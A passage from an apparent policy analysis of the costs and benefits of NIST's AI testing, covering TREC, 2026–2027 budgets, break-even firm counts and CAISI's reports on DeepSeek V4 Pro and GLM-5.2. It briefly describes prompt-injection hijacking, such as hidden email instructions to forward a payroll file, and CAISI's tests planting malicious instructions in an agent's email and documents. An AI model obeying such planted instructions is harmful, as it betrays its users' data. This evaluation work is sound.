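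Varian's view of TREC is another reason for caution about the estimate. In 2008 Varian wrote that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval", and praised NIST to Rowe and colleagues for finding and fixing the field's main problems. But Varian added that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections didn't keep up with the amount of material search companies were using. More than 80% of the search time in the estimate falls in 2004 or later. Search engines may still have used ideas from earlier tests by then, but the companies were also learning from data that NIST didn't have.

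Users probably did benefit, and their benefit may have been larger than all the others, but nobody has measured it well enough to put it in a budget.

### From search engines to AI

TREC is a better guide to AI tests than calibration is, because it compared software on tasks where people had to judge the answers. It shows that a public test can repay its cost by making research cheaper and better, even if it prevents no disasters. It is also a reason to pay for tests that nobody else will build, since researchers asked for a large shared collection 17 years before they got one.

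When TREC began in 1992, its field had no large public test. That isn't true for every AI test now, since chatbots already have Arena and many others. A test of X-ray programs for children's hospitals could be closer to TREC's position if no one else plans to build one.

AI tests may also have much shorter lives. Researchers used TREC's collections for years after the competitions ended, and 75% of the American respondents had published papers based on them. The programs of the 1990s didn't absorb the whole web in training, though researchers already used several collections to avoid tuning a system too closely to one. For the $1 million test that saves users $600,000 a year, the ratio depends heavily on how long it lasts:

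| Useful life | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 1.08 |
| 10 years | 4.2 |

A good AI test could therefore cost more than it saves if developers train on it within a year, even if it saves its users as much each year as TREC-style collections did. Keeping the questions secret or replacing them cheaply could improve the ratio of benefits to costs more than making the test slightly more accurate.

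Varian's criticism also applies to AI. The largest AI developers have more computing power and user data than NIST, so they may soon outgrow a public test meant to help them improve their models. Hospitals and other buyers don't have those resources, so they can't outgrow it in the same way. But the TREC study didn't measure what buyers gained from choosing a better search product, so we can't use its ratios to estimate what a better choice of X-ray program is worth.

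NIST could learn more about the benefits of its AI tests than economists learned about those of TREC. Link and Scott advise program managers to collect evidence of benefits while a program is running, rather than rely on people's memories nearly two decades later. When a hospital contributes X-rays to a test, NIST could first ask which AI program it plans to buy and what it would spend on its own trial. A year later, NIST could check which one the hospital bought and whether it ran the trial anyway. NIST could also ask the same questions of hospitals that didn't contribute. The answers would still involve some guesswork, but they would be about real purchases.

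## What government spends and how large the benefits must be

Nobody knows what NIST's AI work is worth, but we can calculate how many firms it would have to help to cover its cost. The cost comes from budget documents, but the other inputs are assumptions, and reasonable ones give answers ranging from hundreds of firms to hundreds of thousands.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Up to $10 million was for the AI centre, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures for 2026 and sets out what the White House wants for 2027:

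| NIST program | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| All AI work | $56 million | $73 million |
| AI centre (part of the line above) | $11 million | $27 million |
| Quantum science | $90 million | $62 million |
| Biotechnology | $57 million | $38 million |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | $253 million | $204 million |
| All laboratory programs | $844 million | $729 million |

AI gets about 7% of NIST's laboratory money, much less than quantum science. NIST also has a one-off $10 million for AI evaluation from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* argues that the lack of a central testing resource holds back AI adoption, but doesn't estimate by how much. The investment dates from 2024, so the calculations below leave it out of the yearly cost.

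The AI centre would get all of the $17 million increase except about $1 million for inflation. The money would pay for 34 new positions, faster testing, and more research and published reports. The request would also cut nine other laboratory programs by a total of $145 million, about nine times what it adds for AI. Research in metrology, the field behind household electricity meters, would lose a fifth of its funding.

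Congress has not agreed to this plan. The House version gives the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The Senate committee published its draft on 12 November after a long delay (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The summary gives NIST as a whole $1.1 billion, compared with the $854 million requested, and names AI as a priority without giving a figure for it (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Funding levels and conditions were both unsettled on 19 November (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

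Congress may also give the centre a permanent legal basis. In June the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032. An authorization permits spending but doesn't supply the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. He admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

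### Which work still counts

If alignment is easy and we set catastrophic misuse aside, most of NIST's AI work keeps its value, but some of the centre's doesn't.

| Work | How much of its value remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical methods | Nearly all | Every test score has some uncertainty |
| Neutral tests, such as those of face recognition | Nearly all | Obedient systems still differ in accuracy |
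| Standards and the AI RMF | Most | They mainly concern ordinary faults |
| Tests of whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent | Most | Thieves can trick an obedient agent |
| Tests of hacking ability | Some | The same skill finds flaws in a firm's own software |
| Comparisons of American and Chinese models | Some | Companies choose between them |
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | None | We have set this harm aside |

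Hijacking is on the list because obedience doesn't prevent it. An agent that reads a company's email may find a message with hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. Even an agent that tries only to serve its user can mistakenly follow them, just as a loyal employee can fall for a forged message from the boss.

About $45 million of the $55 million goes to work outside the centre, so most of the 2026 budget still counts when catastrophic risk is set aside. A smaller share of the 2027 increase does. The increase would raise the centre's share of NIST's AI money from 20% to 37%, and NIST lists cyber, chemical and biological threats and the analysis of Chinese models among its main purposes. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could therefore support the existing budget but oppose the increase.

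An estimate that leaves out the benefits of a biological weapons test should also leave out the test's cost. The budget doesn't list that cost separately, so the calculations below count the whole $55 million against ordinary benefits. This makes the program look somewhat worse than it is.

### What the centre's reports offer buyers

The centre's reports on Chinese models include both kinds of work. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, a finding that mainly interests people who follow the competition between the US and China. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also compared prices and found DeepSeek cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. If a company spends an assumed $100,000 a year on GPT-5.4 mini,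 switching might cut its bill to $47,000 or raise it to $141,000, depending on the task.

The July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gives buyers a reason to distrust a seller's claim. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability. CAISI ran two programming tests. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which a model has to fix real faults in well-known software. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model has to translate a program into another programming language, and the result is checked against hidden test cases.

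| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. It also did significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models in Z.ai's claim. Contamination of the public test could explain part of the difference, but the two tests also measure different skills. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on one but scores far lower on the other. Either way, PortBench is more relevant to a company that wants to translate old software.

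Buyers can also use the results on hijacking. CAISI had each model work as an office assistant and hid malicious instructions in its email, calendar and documents. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI's software also devised attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than other open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not as long as the American models it was compared with.

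Other parts of the report are about misuse. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exercises on building software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A hospital or an insurer can learn almost nothing from these results about which model to buy.

The national-security purpose also affects the ordinary scores. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the capability tests to find out the most the models could do. Customers get versions with those safeguards on, which may refuse some tasks. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and warns that Z.ai's online service could give different results. A report written for buyers would test the product they can buy.

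If the government is going to test these models for national security anyway, publishing the programming scores and prices costs little extra and could easily pay for itself. Someone who thinks the security work is unnecessary can't use this argument, because the information's value to buyers would then have to cover the full cost of the staff, software and computing.

### How many firms would have to benefit

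Let *N* be the number of firms that use NIST's tests and methods, *s* what each saves in a year, and *g* the share of that saving that firms would not have had without government. The program covers its cost, *C*, when

*N* × *s* × *g* = *C*.

This applies the earlier test for public funding, with firms' savings as the only benefit. *C* is the $55 million that Congress set for 2026, and all the other numbers are assumptions. If each firm saves $10,000 a year and the whole saving is due to government, the savings of 5,500 firms cover the cost. If firms would have had nine-tenths of the saving anyway, from private tests or from each other, 55,000 firms are needed.

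| Assumed saving per firm | All due to government | Half due to government | A tenth due to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 55,000 firms | 110,000 firms | 550,000 firms |
| $10,000 | 5,500 firms | 11,000 firms | 55,000 firms |
| $100,000 | 550 firms | 1,100 firms | 5,500 firms |

A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus won't save $10,000 on testing. Savings of that size are more likely at large firms, and only about 20,000 of the roughly six million U.S. firms with employees have 500 or more. The program could plausibly reach 5,500 of these large firms, but 55,000 is more than twice the number that exist.

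The table covers the case where each year's spending helps firms for only one year. If a test stays useful for longer, the same $55 million keeps producing savings. The next table uses the same assumed saving of $10,000 a year, with the first year's saving counted in full and later ones discounted at 7% a year.

| Assumed useful life | Half due to government | A tenth due to government |
|---|---|---|
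| 6 months | 22,000 firms | 110,000 firms |
| 1 year | 11,000 firms | 55,000 firms |
| 2 years | 5,700 firms | 28,400 firms |
| 5 years | 2,500 firms | 12,500 firms |

The savings from longer-lasting tests accumulate only if NIST can spend next year's money on something new instead of replacing tests that are no longer useful.

Staff time is also only part of the benefit. In the invented example of 400 hospitals, a shared test was worth $26 million, of which $16 million came from better purchases. Three such tests would cover NIST's $55 million AI budget if government deserved all the credit, and 22 would cover it if government deserved a tenth. In a real case, the American organizations surveyed about TREC, NIST's search-engine tests, said they would pay $5.2 million for another year. About eleven programs that valuable would match the AI budget, ignoring inflation since 2009.

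Adding the $36 million that 1,000 firms might spend on AI RMF paperwork, which is outside the government budget, would raise the total cost to $91 million. If each firm that benefited gained $10,000, the number of firms needed to cover the cost would rise from 5,500 to 9,100, even if all of the benefit were credited to government.

The share due to government matters as much as the size of the saving, and it varies between projects. It is probably small for another chatbot ranking, but could be close to 100% for a study of whether X-ray test scores predict results in hospitals. NIST can therefore improve its chances of breaking even by choosing projects that nobody else would fund, even if they save each firm somewhat less.

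### What the next dollar buys

A program can be worth its whole budget and still be a poor place to spend more. The best projects may already have funding, and an extra report may cover a model that few companies use.

NIST's forecasts give a rough idea of what more money would buy. With its existing $11 million, the centre expects to publish four reports on leading models in 2027, or one for every $2.75 million. The extra $16 million would double the number to eight, so each additional report would cost $4 million. If we assume that a report saves each firm $10,000 and that half of the saving is due to government, 800 firms would have to benefit from each additional report to cover its cost.

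The forecasts improve later, which makes sense because the centre has to hire people and build tests before it can use those tests on many models. NIST expects twelve reports in 2029 with the increase and five without it. If the extra funding stayed at $16 million, each additional report would cost about $2.3 million, close to the $2.2 million average for the first five. These figures overstate the cost of a report because the funding also pays for the centre's other work.

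NIST's target counts reports, not the people who use them, so a report on a model that no American company is considering counts as much as one that changes a thousand purchases. The additional AI money could also fund other work at NIST, such as the metrology research that would lose $53 million. The high returns on some older measurement programs don't prove that this cut is a mistake, but there is no comparable evidence for the AI increase.

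### Tests that wear out

All five models in the GLM-5.2 report scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests. CAISI built these tests from 2024 and 2025 student competitions, so by July 2026 they were already nearly useless for telling the best models apart. A government program that kept paying for tests like these would be near the six-month row of the table.

But some of what NIST pays for stays useful longer. PortBench still separated the same models by tens of points, and a formula for comparing two scores still works when a new model appears. Results go out of date faster than tests because buyers soon have newer models to consider. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment about a month after the model's release. If we assume that buyers consider a model for six months, a one-month wait uses up a sixth of that time, and a four-month wait two-thirds. For reports on particular models,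 speed may therefore be worth more than extra precision.

### If AI makes private testing cheap

AI systems can already write test questions, run other models and analyse the results, so a firm may soon be able to do its own trial for very little money. If a shared test then saves each firm $1,000 instead of $10,000, the number of firms needed for the savings to match government spending rises from 5,500 to 55,000, assuming all the savings are credited to government.

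But AI can reduce NIST's costs too. If the same work costs $5.5 million instead of $55 million, 5,500 firms are again enough. Cheap AI weakens the case for public testing only where it lowers private costs more than public costs, or where it removes the need to share anything.

That is most likely for tasks that software can check automatically, such as translating a program. A company can give three models some of its own code and see which translation works. It is least likely for X-rays, because even a very capable AI tester needs scans with confirmed diagnoses. Firms will also have a new problem if they use one developer's model to compare itself with a rival's, because the model may not be neutral.

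If private testing becomes cheap, NIST should spend less on running benchmarks and more on reference data and on checking that the AI testers are reliable.

### Political direction

Of the 2027 increase, $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request also lists America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as an aim. A tester with that aim isn't neutral between an American seller and a Chinese one. The White House has also already told NIST what to remove from the AI RMF.

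Lost trust directly affects the break-even calculation. Suppose 11,000 firms could each save $5,000 by using the government's results, enough to cover the program's $55 million cost. If half of them ignore the results because they suspect political pressure, the savings fall to $27.5 million and the program costs more than it saves, even if every score is correct.

The two model reports don't look rigged to help American companies. They include findings that favour the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek's lower prices and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores.

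Political pressure could more easily affect which models and questions the centre chooses. Both reports assess a Chinese model and use American ones for comparison. A reader learns in detail how readily GLM-5.2 helps with an attack, but a company choosing between two American models has only the comparison tables to use.

NIST could limit this discretion by announcing in advance how it will select models. For example, it could commit to running the same tests on the ten models American firms use most, whatever their country of origin. It could also let an outside laboratory repeat a sample of the private tests. Congress could write both conditions into the bill that authorizes the centre, making them harder for a later administration to drop.
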